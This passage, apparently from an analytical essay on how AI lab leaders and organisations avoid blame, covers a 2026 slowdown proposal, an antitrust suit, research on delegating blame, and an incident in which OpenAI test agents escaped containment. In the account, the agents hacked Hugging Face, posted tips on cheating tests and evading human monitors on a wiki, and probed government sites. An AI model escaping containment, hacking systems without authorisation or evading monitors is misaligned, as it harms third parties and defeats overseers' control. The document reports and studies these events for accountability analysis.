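Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him within nine hours. None of them now had to be alone in telling investors that his company should slow down.

### The antitrust suit and the White House accord

Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. They argue that the leaders' statements on September 12 amounted to an illegal agreement to slow progress, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable (Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026)).

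American antitrust law generally allows companies to behave alike if each decides for itself, but not to agree with rivals to limit competition. The plaintiffs therefore have to show that the four leaders made an agreement, rather than just supporting the same idea in public. Companies may usually lobby the government together, and the plaintiffs say they don't object to that. Amodei had anticipated the legal problem and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that the labs did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work.

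Whatever the court decides, the lawsuit makes acting together riskier for lab leaders. Investors can blame a chief executive who slows down alone, and customers can now sue one who slows down with rivals. A government-ordered slowdown would protect the chief executive from both, so leaders have a selfish reason to ask for regulation even if they also sincerely want it.

The government instead chose a voluntary accord, which President Trump called "morally binding". On September 29 he signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies promised to adopt internal controls, have an independent auditor check them and set up a board committee to review the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says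 top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). None of these steps limits how fast a company may develop its models.

The audits could still change who gets blamed. Directors who receive a critical report can't easily claim later that nobody told them about a problem. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) notes that the accord states that each company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. A lab chief will therefore find it harder to defend a decision by pointing to an industry standard. But an executive could also cite a favourable audit in their own defence, and a company that breaks a voluntary promise may suffer little beyond damage to its reputation. In the same week, Senator Josh Hawley announced a bill to make AI companies liable for reckless design.

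### Conviction, commercial interest and politics

Lab leaders have not cited avoiding blame as a reason to slow down together. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that he wanted to slow down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He thought a more capable swarm of agents could take over the whole internet within six to twelve months. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who has taken in the stakes.

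Critics suspect commercial motives when a lab leader proposes slowing down. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed a coordinated slowdown. If everyone slows down, a company in front has less to lose and can keep its lead for longer. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused him of trying to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic.

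Commercial interest explains some people's support better than others'. OpenAI was behind Anthropic, so it would not obviously benefit from a slowdown that kept the companies in the same order. Altman said in September that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. That delayed a large payout for its investors, but it also meant Altman would not have to justify a slowdown to public shareholders.

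Politics probably affected when the CEOs proposed slowing down. Congressional elections were less than two months away, and an Anthropic researcher had just resigned with a public warning about AI. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He said that if they didn't, people would know the proposal was a bid for "regulatory capture" or an election ploy.

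Fear of blame fits the leaders' preference for acting together, but so do the other explanations. Someone who sincerely believed that AI was dangerous would also worry that slowing down alone would hand the lead to a less careful rival. Amodei's offer to let in outside evaluators is harder to explain by fear of blame, because people who can watch the staff at work and report incidents make it easier to trace a failure to him. Amodei wrote in a second essay that November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), that AI's risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it". A chief executive who mainly wanted to escape blame would be unlikely to write that.

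## How decision makers make themselves harder to blame

Amodei offered to let outside evaluators in, but other decision makers have made their failures harder to trace. They hand the decision to somebody else, avoid leaving a record, say only what nobody can hold against them, or report so much that the important warnings get lost. These practices can make them less likely to be blamed without making anyone safer, though people also do these things for ordinary reasons.

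### Passing the decision on

A chief executive who doesn't want to answer for a release can let a committee decide. Hood would call this an agency strategy, and laboratory experiments suggest it works. The economists Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher gave one player a choice between sharing money equally among four people and taking most of it for himself and a partner. The player could also let the partner choose. When the partner made the selfish choice, people mostly punished the partner rather than the player who had delegated the decision. Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, cite later experiments in which players escaped blame even when they delegated to someone who had no real power or no fair option to choose.

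A chief executive can appoint the members of a release committee, control what they see and set their deadline. The members may understand the tests better than the chief executive does, which is a good reason to have a committee. But if they can't delay the launch, the committee gives the public more people to blame and no extra protection.

Hiring an outside evaluator can also give false comfort if the evaluator depends on the company for work. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants used to choose and pay the auditors who checked their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues compared the auditors' reports with independent readings and found that 59% of plants broke the limit for particulates, while the auditors had reported only 7%. For some plants, the researchers then assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors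 reported far more honestly, and the plants they audited cut their pollution. AI evaluators are harder to check, because there is no standard instrument for measuring how dangerous a model is.

Managers can pass decisions to software too. When passengers complained that Lufthansa's fares had jumped after Air Berlin went bankrupt in 2017, Lufthansa blamed its automated booking system. The head of Germany's cartel office replied that companies can't hide behind algorithms. Feier and colleagues tested whether delegating a decision to an algorithm does protect the decision maker from blame.

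Each of the 149 participants solved ten logic puzzles, then chose whether their own answers or a substitute's would determine if a third person got a bonus. For about half, the substitute was another participant. For the rest, it was an algorithm that the researchers had programmed to make as many mistakes as the people in the room. The third person could raise or cut the decision maker's pay by up to €4, and had to set the amount for each possible choice and outcome before learning what had happened.

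When the bonus was lost, people in the algorithm group gave an average of €0.85 to someone who had relied on their own work and €1.30 to someone who had delegated. In the group where the work could be delegated to a person, the averages were €0.73 and €0.83, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the outcome was good, delegating made no significant difference in either group. Decision makers therefore seemed to escape some blame by delegating to a machine, but not by delegating to a person.

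This result is fragile. It was the only significant one of four comparisons (p = 0.041), and the researchers didn't directly test whether the two groups differed. A rough calculation from their published figures gives a p-value of about 0.2 for that difference. Participants also didn't try to exploit the machine. They delegated to it 56% of the time and to a person 46% of the time, which isn't a significant difference. Those who thought they had made more mistakes were more likely to delegate. Most participants were probably just trying to win the bonus for the third person.

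Blaming a machine may not protect the people behind it from blame. In *Blaming Humans and Machines*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) ran three studies of how 1,153 people blame an AI system, its developers and its users for a harmful decision. Participants blamed both developers and users heavily. Whether they also blamed the AI depended mainly on whether they thought it made sense to blame a machine at all. Blame stayed the same when the system gave a simple reason for its decision, unless the reason was plainly discriminatory. In that case, participants blamed the developers and users more but did not blame the machine more.

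A lab and its customer therefore can't assume they will split a fixed amount of blame, as the four executives did in the earlier calculation. But the participants judged short scenarios, whereas in a real scandal lawyers and press officers would try to influence who gets blamed.

Blame can also fall on whoever was closest to the machine. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, this one protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator", according to EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers in industry.

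Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) gives Air France Flight 447 as the clearest example. In 2009, ice blocked the plane's speed sensors during a storm, and the autopilot switched off. The pilots reacted wrongly and stalled the plane, killing all 228 people on board. But they had little practice flying by hand at that height, because the autopilot normally did it, and they had to take over just as conditions became difficult.

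MIT Technology Review compares the crash with one in Arizona in 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber but charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who had been looking at a phone. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and got probation. Federal investigators found that her inattention was the probable cause, but also criticised Uber for doing too little to keep its drivers alert. Uber's engineers hadn't designed the software to allow for pedestrians outside crossings.

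Most people who watch a machine that is nearly always right eventually stop concentrating, though punishing an inattentive operator may make the next one more alert for a while. Only the company can change the software or the length of the shifts, and it has less reason to do so if the operator takes the blame. A lab could put an employee in the same position by requiring them to approve everything an AI agent does. Someone with 600 approvals in an eight-hour day has 48 seconds for each, so they would be responsible for decisions they rarely had time to understand.

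### Leaving no record

Investigators have trouble tracing a decision if nobody wrote it down or somebody deleted the messages about it. In 2008, when Google was facing antitrust scrutiny, its executives told employees to be careful what they wrote, and the company stopped saving internal chats by default. When Epic Games sued Google over its app store in 2020, Google had a legal duty to preserve relevant messages, but it left employees to decide which chats to keep, and the others disappeared after 24 hours.

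Judge James Donato found in 2023 that Google had fallen far short of its duty to preserve evidence. He told jurors they could assume the missing chats would have hurt Google's case, and they found against the company. In a separate case about Google's search engine, Judge Amit Mehta wrote in 2024 that he was "taken aback" by how far Google went to avoid creating a paper trail, though he imposed no penalty for it. Google said it took its duty seriously and had handed over millions of documents. In 2023 it began saving chats automatically for employees involved in such cases.

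These cases were about competition, so they don't show that missing chats put anyone in danger. But if a lab treated messages about safety tests the same way, investigators might never learn who knew about a bad result, and the lab's own engineers would lose evidence of what went wrong. A jury instruction like Donato's can punish concealment separately from the harm, but his hurt the company, not the individuals whose messages had vanished.

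A company can also keep a record but use lawyers to withhold it from outsiders. American courts generally can't force a company to reveal confidential communications in which it sought legal advice. This privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts, so sending a test result to a lawyer doesn't make the result secret, though outsiders may not know there is a result to ask for.

In September 2025, current and former Meta employees gave Congress documents about the company's research on children who used its virtual reality products. They alleged that Meta had tightened its control of sensitive research after a former employee, Frances Haugen, leaked internal studies in 2021. They said the company suggested that researchers avoid words such as "illegal" and involve lawyers so that attorney-client privilege would protect their work. One researcher, Jason Sattizahn, said his manager had made him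 delete a recording in which a teenager said adults had made sexual advances to his younger brother.

Meta said the employees had stitched a few examples together into a false narrative, and that it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety, since the start of 2022. It also said privacy rules require companies to delete information they collect from children under 13 without a parent's consent. The next month, a judge in Washington, D.C., ruled that privilege didn't protect some advice from Meta's lawyers about research on teenagers, because there was evidence that the lawyers had told researchers to limit their findings to reduce the company's liability. Meta replied that these were routine legal discussions and that nobody had destroyed any findings.

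Meta's count of approved studies doesn't show what its researchers felt free to ask or write. The company's lawyers may have had a fair reason to stop researchers from calling something illegal without knowing the law. But researchers who learn to write vaguely deprive their own managers of information. Companies that expect leaks have a stronger incentive not to investigate, because a lab that studies whether its chatbot feeds users' delusions creates evidence that a plaintiff could use.

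Robert Hazell, Ben Worthy and Mark Glover of University College London studied the effect of Britain's Freedom of Information Act on central government and found little sign that officials were keeping fewer records. Some officials thought that having no record would get them into more trouble than an embarrassing one. Politicians often say that openness laws discourage officials from writing things down. Tony Blair, whose government passed the Act, later called himself a "nincompoop" for doing so, because he thought governments needed to discuss difficult questions in confidence. A parliamentary committee reviewed the evidence in 2012 and couldn't conclude with any certainty that the Act had had a chilling effect. Informal decisions also have other causes. In July 2004, six months before the public could use the Act, the Butler review criticised Blair's government for its informal decision-making.

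The British research has a weakness, since nobody can count the notes that officials didn't write, and officials may not admit that they avoided writing them. But some officials did avoid leaving records. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a senior Scottish official, Ken Thomson, reminded colleagues that the public could obtain their chat under freedom of information law and told them to know where the "clear chat" button was. The Scottish Government said its staff could delete informal messages once they had copied anything important to the official record.

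On balance, the British evidence suggests that labs could keep more records without losing much candour. A rule that made them preserve their test results and the names of everyone who approved a release would probably do more good than harm, even if it led people to hold some conversations off the record.

### Saying only what is safe

People who know there will be a record can still be careful about what goes into it. Researchers had an unusual chance to study this at the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates. Staff had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed that staff later erased the tapes and kept no other full record. In October 1993, when the committee was under pressure from Congress, most members learned that typed transcripts still existed. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts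 after a five-year delay, and members could expect it to publish new ones on the same terms. The chairman, Alan Greenspan, had warned that publication would produce "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, used software to compare transcripts from the four years before the discovery with those from the four years after. Prat had earlier argued on theoretical grounds that experts may conform when outsiders can see what they recommend. In the two main parts of each meeting, members first described the economy, mostly from prepared material, and then debated interest rates. After the discovery, they used 53% more numbers when describing the economy. When debating interest rates, they spoke for longer but asked 29% fewer questions and made 16% fewer separate contributions.

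Some of these changes may have had other causes. The economy was different, and the Federal Reserve had started to edit the transcripts lightly, which could have removed short remarks. To help separate out these causes, Hansen and colleagues compared newer members with veterans, since people without an established reputation have more reason to worry about what outsiders think. Compared with colleagues who had 20 more years of experience, newer members responded to the change by bringing more data and a wider range of subjects to the first discussion. In the second discussion, they asked fewer questions, kept to a narrower range of subjects and became slightly less likely to disagree with Greenspan. The researchers found almost no such effects when they ran the same comparison around an arbitrary date in 1990.

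Members who prepare more have better information to share, but they share less of it if they conform. To see which effect was stronger, Hansen and colleagues measured how much each member's choice of topics influenced what other members talked about later. Newer members became more influential, particularly on Greenspan, and the researchers conclude that the gain from preparation was at least as important as the loss from conformity. This evidence is indirect because the measure doesn't show whether the committee set better interest rates. A newcomer who guessed what Greenspan wanted to talk about would also look influential, but would have had little reason to bring up a wider range of subjects.

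A lab's release committee members would have more to fear from a record of their meetings than Federal Reserve officials did. Prosecutors could subpoena the minutes within weeks of an accident, and a doubt someone raised and then dropped could end up in a headline. The Federal Reserve's experience suggests that the lab should ask each member for a written assessment before the meeting, since being on the record seems to encourage preparation. The lab might leave the early discussion off the record so people feel free to ask basic questions. But the committee would still have to record its decision, its reasons and any dissent, or members could settle everything privately. Even the Federal Reserve's transcripts missed some of the persuasion, because Greenspan used to visit other governors before meetings to tell them which way he was leaning.

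### Reporting everything

When the law punishes people for failing to report a danger, their safest course may be to report everything. Banks, for example, have to tell the authorities about transactions that might be money laundering. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) shows how heavy fines for missing a case can leave the authorities worse informed. A bank's staff know which transactions they suspect most, but if they also report the ones they barely suspect, the authorities can't tell which reports matter.

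A hypothetical bank notices 10,000 odd transactions a month. It strongly suspects 100 of them, 30% of which are money laundering. It mildly suspects another 900, 2% of which are laundering. The other 9,000 are just unusual, and 0.1% of them are laundering. Each report costs the bank $50 in staff time. If the bank fails to report a real case, the authorities discover it too late to stop the crime, and they fine the bank. The bank therefore reports a transaction whenever the chance of laundering multiplied by the fine is more than $50. The authorities can investigate only 100 reports a month, and they pick them at random because the reports all look alike.

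| Fine for each missed case | Reports a month | Real cases among them | Real cases investigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $1,000 | 100 | 30 | 30 |
| $10,000 | 1,000 | 48 | About 5 |
| $100,000 | 10,000 | 57 | About 0.6 |

The bank loses less by staying silent than by reporting when the fine is only $100, so some punishment is necessary. If the fine is raised to $100,000, the bank reports every real case and nobody can accuse it of hiding anything, but the authorities investigate only about one real case every two months.

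Takáts suggests lowering the fines and charging banks a fee for each report. In the example, a bank facing a fine of $10,000 expects to lose $200 if it ignores a mild suspicion. A fee of $200 would raise the cost of a report to $250, so the bank would go back to reporting only its strong suspicions. The bank could also rank its reports, and the authorities would then investigate 30 real cases however many reports they received. But if the bank wrongly ranks a transaction as low risk, the ranking becomes evidence against it, so a bank that fears blame will be tempted to mark everything as urgent.

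Takáts found that the available evidence was consistent with the model, but more pressure doesn't always produce useless reports. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) found in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* that Italian banks filed more reports after an inspection, especially if the authorities then took some kind of action, and that the increase wasn't limited to low-quality reports. Inspections may work better than fines because inspectors can examine how a bank looks for suspicious transactions, and a bank that looks more carefully will find more real cases. Some Italian banks may also have been reporting too little before they were inspected, like the bank in the first row of the table.

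California now requires frontier labs to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Because there are few such labs, they are unlikely to swamp officials with reports the way thousands of banks can. Overload is a bigger danger inside the labs, where automated monitors can flag huge numbers of conversations and agent actions. If every reviewer escalates flags for fear of being the one who missed something, the head of safety will receive thousands of warnings and not know which to read first.

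### What companies tell the public

AI companies have been disclosing less about their models, which might suggest that their leaders fear blame. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose, from their training data to their handling of safety incidents. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025.

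Part of this fall comes from changes to the index. Only nine questions stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers made some of the others stricter. Seven companies reported on their own practices, down from 14 the year before, so the researchers had to look for the other six companies' disclosures themselves. They also scored four companies for the first time, all of which finished in the bottom half. Without those four, the average would have been about 49.

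Some companies did become more secretive. In 2024, AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, disclosed the computing power and energy it had used to train its model, but in 2025 it did not. Meta's score on the index dropped from 60 to 31. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), the index team's summary, notes that Meta released its flagship Llama 4 model without a technical report. British lawmakers criticized Google for publishing its Gemini 2.5 documents late.

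Several of the gaps are what one would expect from people who fear blame. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four published the results of pre-release risk tests when the model came out. Wan and colleagues point out that impressive abilities help sell a model, while evidence of its risks could help someone sue. Only three disclosed how they organise the staff who work on their models, and Florida's prosecutors demanded organisational charts, among other documents, from OpenAI. Yet all 13 published their terms of use, which can help a company defend itself in court.

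But companies have other reasons to keep quiet. They disclose especially little about training data and computing power. Copyright holders are suing over training data, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one case, so companies may be protecting their money more than anyone's career. Computing power is a competitive advantage. Amazon, Google and OpenAI didn't fully disclose even basic facts such as their models' size and architecture, which would help a rival more than a prosecutor. One company that declined to take part in the index said its team was too busy to write a report.

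Fear of lawsuits also can't easily explain why IBM scored 95 and xAI scored 14, since both are American companies under the same laws. IBM sells mainly to businesses, which may want to know how a model was made before they build products on it. The index also measures only what companies tell the public, so a company's score doesn't show how well it keeps internal records that a court could demand, or whether it puts its hardest release decisions in writing.

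## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to. OpenAI and several outside groups have since published much about what OpenAI's staff noticed, when, and whom they told, so the case can be used to study how people handle information that might get them blamed.

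### The missed warnings

OpenAI's staff had at least three chances to stop the agents. In late May, an internal team saw an agent communicating with others through an improvised message board, and agents accessing the internet without permission. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents that were using the message board during a hacking test. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On July 5, after the agents had crashed an internal service, responders found that someone had taken control of it. They rebuilt the service, fixed the weaknesses they knew about and restarted the hacking tests on July 7. The agents were back on the internet the next day.

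OpenAI's technical report on these events, published on August 26, says the message board was "not apparent" to the leaders handling the July 5 incident. Other responders at the company had identified the board eight days earlier, but the information had not reached the leaders who needed it.

OpenAI partly blames its procedures, because agents behaving in new ways didn't fit its usual categories of safety and security incidents. An on-call engineer may also have worried about being blamed for stopping an expensive test over a false alarm. That is a guess, since nobody has published the reasons for the June 27 decision. The report identifies the people involved in the warnings only by role, such as "on-call response staff". This protects a junior employee from being blamed for an organisational failure, but it also prevents outsiders from learning the seniority of those who knew about the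 warnings.

### How OpenAI learned of its own role

Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had broken into its systems. The next day OpenAI, a customer, contacted the company to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. On July 19 another alert led OpenAI's staff to investigate their own agents, and on July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in, and its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder.

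OpenAI announced its role on July 21. By then, silence would probably have been pointless, because Hugging Face had evidence that led to OpenAI. The quick announcement is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI's leaders would have done if Hugging Face had noticed nothing.

The announcement was titled "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation". Hood might call this a presentational strategy, since it makes the company whose agents broke in sound like a helper. The title was also partly true. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's collaboration.

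In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) plainly accepted that its models were responsible, but did not mention the warnings in May, June and early July. It called its findings preliminary, and the investigation was only two days old. A week later, it added that the agents had used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on other services. It also clarified that the "pre-release model" in the announcement was a research prototype it had never intended to release.

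### What OpenAI admitted in August

OpenAI published the worst facts about its conduct in the August 26 report, including the decision not to stop the test on June 27. Outsiders had no obvious way to discover that decision without a leak or a subpoena, so a company that only wanted to avoid blame might have left it out.

The company's wording was less consistent. The technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post published the same day, says the signals "should have". The second wording admits a mistake and would be much more useful to a plaintiff's lawyer. The wording may differ only because different people wrote the two documents.

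OpenAI's outside lawyers hired experts, including the security company CrowdStrike, to help with the response. Companies often hire investigators through lawyers after a break-in, partly in the hope that legal privilege will keep the findings out of court. OpenAI has published many of the facts, but outsiders can't compare its report with what the experts told the lawyers.

Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the report also omits the exact instructions OpenAI gave the agents and contains less technical evidence than Hugging Face's own account. Omitting the instructions is weak evidence of concealment, because OpenAI had agreed to let outside investigators examine them.

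### Six days on site

Those investigators were two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between July 29 and August 16. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the records, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

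OpenAI chose the period the investigators could examine, June 26 to July 13, and almost all the records they read dated from July 7 or later. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, all about the agents and the test. Six resembled questions METR had proposed for investigations of this kind, and OpenAI requested the seventh, on whether the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour.

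None of the questions covered what OpenAI's staff had known or done. The May sighting was before the agreed period, and although the June 27 alert fell within it, the agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its plans to fix the problem. METR therefore couldn't check the parts of OpenAI's account that matter most for deciding who was to blame. It did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and confirming the report's claims was not part of its job.

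OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report. It limited the public version to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, citing intellectual property; the private version had more than 100. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

Within these limits, OpenAI became more open as the inquiry went on. It had planned a single two-day visit and supplied about 285 agent records it had selected. When the investigators complained in a draft that the data were incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and gave them a much broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. It also let them question nine of its researchers. METR thanked the company and called the exercise an excellent precedent.

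*OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports two criticisms of the inquiry. The policy researcher Peter Wildeford compared it to investigating a plane crash after someone has destroyed the wreckage. David Krueger of the University of Montreal said METR's access was "entirely at OpenAI's discretion", which gives evaluators a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

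METR partly concedes Krueger's point. Its investigators write that they knew a harsh report might discourage labs from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting, editing and redactions. They stand by their conclusions. METR disclosed this pressure, unlike the Gujarat auditors, who hid their bias.

The investigators also had too much material to read themselves, so they had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the break-in. They could not rule out that it had misled them.

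### Pauses and new monitoring

OpenAI's most costly response was to stop work. It ended the hacking tests on July 20 and reported by July 23 that it had shut down everything using the same family of research models. It later found another version still running and shut it down on July 29. It also paused some training of models it planned to release and moved staff to security and safety work. On August 26 its largest planned training run was still on hold.

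The pauses gave OpenAI time to repair its test environment before it ran more models that could escape from it. This looks like real caution, but a company that feared only blame might have paused too, because a second break-in a month later would have been almost impossible to defend.

A new rule may matter more in the long run. After the most serious alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. Somebody would then need a reason to let a test continue, whereas on June 27 somebody needed a reason to stop it. American bank supervisors have similarly had to justify waiting since 1991. The rule will cause some pointless interruptions, but it also gives a nervous engineer a good answer when a researcher asks why the experiment stopped.

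OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This may be too optimistic, because the company improved its monitors using what it learned from this incident. They should be good at recognising it, but the next group of agents may behave differently.

These monitors work largely by reading the reasoning that a model writes down as it works. On September 3, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it said was "less monitorable" than earlier models. Six days later, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked Altman in a letter why OpenAI, only weeks after its agents had evaded monitoring, had released a model that could do so more easily. The release doesn't cancel the benefit of the earlier pauses, and Astra may have had other safeguards that made up for the weaker monitoring. But it is hard to call OpenAI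 cautious when it invested in a monitoring method and then released a model on which that method works less well.

OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee that can delay releases. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, has testified that the committee formally asked for a delay twice and met no resistance, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring. Senator Blumenthal asked when the committee had learned of the break-in and whether the company had rejected any of its advice. The answers would show whether the directors made decisions or only received briefings.

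### Attorneys general and other labs

Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI the subpoena in the same week as the August report. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* that attorneys general in other states asked the company to preserve internal documents. On July 29, OpenAI had already promised a technical report, so the subpoena can't explain why the company wrote one, though it might have affected the wording.

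The requests to preserve documents probably did more to discourage concealment, especially after Google's missing chats had counted against it in court. Anyone at OpenAI who wanted to leave the June 27 decision out of the report had to consider that prosecutors might find it later and ask why it was missing, so being open about it could be a form of self-protection.

In the weeks after the break-in became public, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also hacked real systems during testing. OpenAI's announcement may have prompted the other labs to search their own records. It may also have made admitting failures less risky, since a company that admits a failure after a rival attracts less attention than one that goes first. Both effects would give the public useful information.

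### What outsiders found in September

On September 4, the Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers, reported that OpenAI's agents had spent about two months using a nearly abandoned German wiki as a message board. The agents had made more than 15,000 edits, many of them tips on cheating in tests or avoiding human monitors. The activity stopped abruptly after visitors arrived at the wiki from web addresses linked to OpenAI. The researchers inferred that staff had discovered the agents and shut them down, apparently by June.

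Nolan reports that unnamed employees told Reuters they had known about the episode for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured employees, but the accusation was about executives. On September 5 the company acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). It said the industry had no standard for reporting such behaviour and promised to publish its own framework.

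OpenAI had a reasonable argument that the wiki was a minor matter. The agents hadn't broken into anything, and no American law required the company to report what they had done. But European rules require labs to report serious incidents to the European Union. On September 7, the European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki, but would not say when it arrived. If the report arrived in June, OpenAI had told a regulator promptly without telling the public. If it arrived in September, journalists may have prompted it.

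Representatives Greg Casar and Pat Ryan had already asked OpenAI about other incidents in a letter on August 10, and Ryan says the company refused to say whether it knew of similar cases. OpenAI replied on August 31, four days before the wiki became public. Casar's office called the reply "insufficient", partly because OpenAI had not released its logs.

More sites soon turned up. Satter and Seetharaman of Reuters reviewed the work of six sets of investigators, who all agreed that the agents had used more than ten other undisclosed websites. One researcher counted 18, and one group counted 23. OpenAI did not explain why it had said nothing for months. Helmut Leitner, who hosts the German wiki, received an unsigned email from the company a few hours after Reuters presented its findings to OpenAI. Leitner said responsibility lay "with the people and organizations behind" the AI.

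Blumenthal's office asked OpenAI to list, by September 24, every incident in which its agents had escaped containment and acted without authorisation. The letter quoted an OpenAI employee who had told *Time* that "related incidents have been happening for a while". On September 25, OpenAI announced that its agents had also used American government websites in unexpected ways. They had read public information on two sites run by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, and public data from the Census Bureau. The company said it had found no sign that the agents had reached private data or changed anything.

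OpenAI said it had discovered this during an ongoing review of its agents' behaviour. Transluce, which had been investigating independently, said it had found new details about the agents' activity on government sites and told OpenAI about them (Huamani and Burke, 2026, *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*). Both statements can be true, but they don't show whether OpenAI would have made the announcement without Transluce.

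The same day, Transluce said that agents which appeared to come from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack an Education Department website. A fuller report on September 30, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), added a failed attempt on Library and Archives Canada and found no case in which the agents had obtained private information. *AI Agents Probed US Education Department and Canadian Archive Sites, Researchers Say* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) notes that by then Transluce did "not confidently attribute" the two attempts to OpenAI. The attempt on the Education Department took place on June 17, and Transluce told the department about it 100 days later. Even skilled investigators may be unable to tell whose agents were responsible unless the labs share their records.

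### Ignorance and concealment

If OpenAI didn't tell the public about something, it may be because nobody in the company knew, because the people who knew didn't tell the company's leaders, or because the leaders decided to say nothing. The timing of the disclosures helps distinguish between these explanations.

| What the public learned | First known sign inside OpenAI | Public disclosure | Who disclosed it |
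|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face | July 20 | July 21 | OpenAI |
| Staff had missed earlier warnings | Late May | August 26 | OpenAI |
| Agents had taken over a German wiki | June, according to outside researchers | September 4 | Nightingale Collective |
| Agents had used government websites | Unknown | September 25 | OpenAI and Transluce |

OpenAI seems not to have known until July 20 that its own agents were responsible for the break-in. If its leaders had known on July 17, they would have had little reason to ask Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data were safe, because the call would have drawn the victim's attention to them.

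Knowledge of the warnings before the break-in was scattered. Different employees knew about the message board in May and June, but the leaders who restarted the tests in July did not understand what it meant. Nobody has shown that anyone hid it from them. But a company can make such ignorance more likely by not requiring staff to pass on warnings, which gives its leaders an honest excuse for not having acted.

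The wiki is the best evidence that OpenAI deliberately kept quiet. Some employees apparently knew, someone seems to have stopped the agents, and the company still said nothing when it published a long report on a related incident. OpenAI hasn't said when its senior leaders found out. On July 28, it told the public that it had found no other activity as severe as the attack on Hugging Face. That appears to be true, and would have been whether or not the company knew about the wiki.

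### The three dismissals

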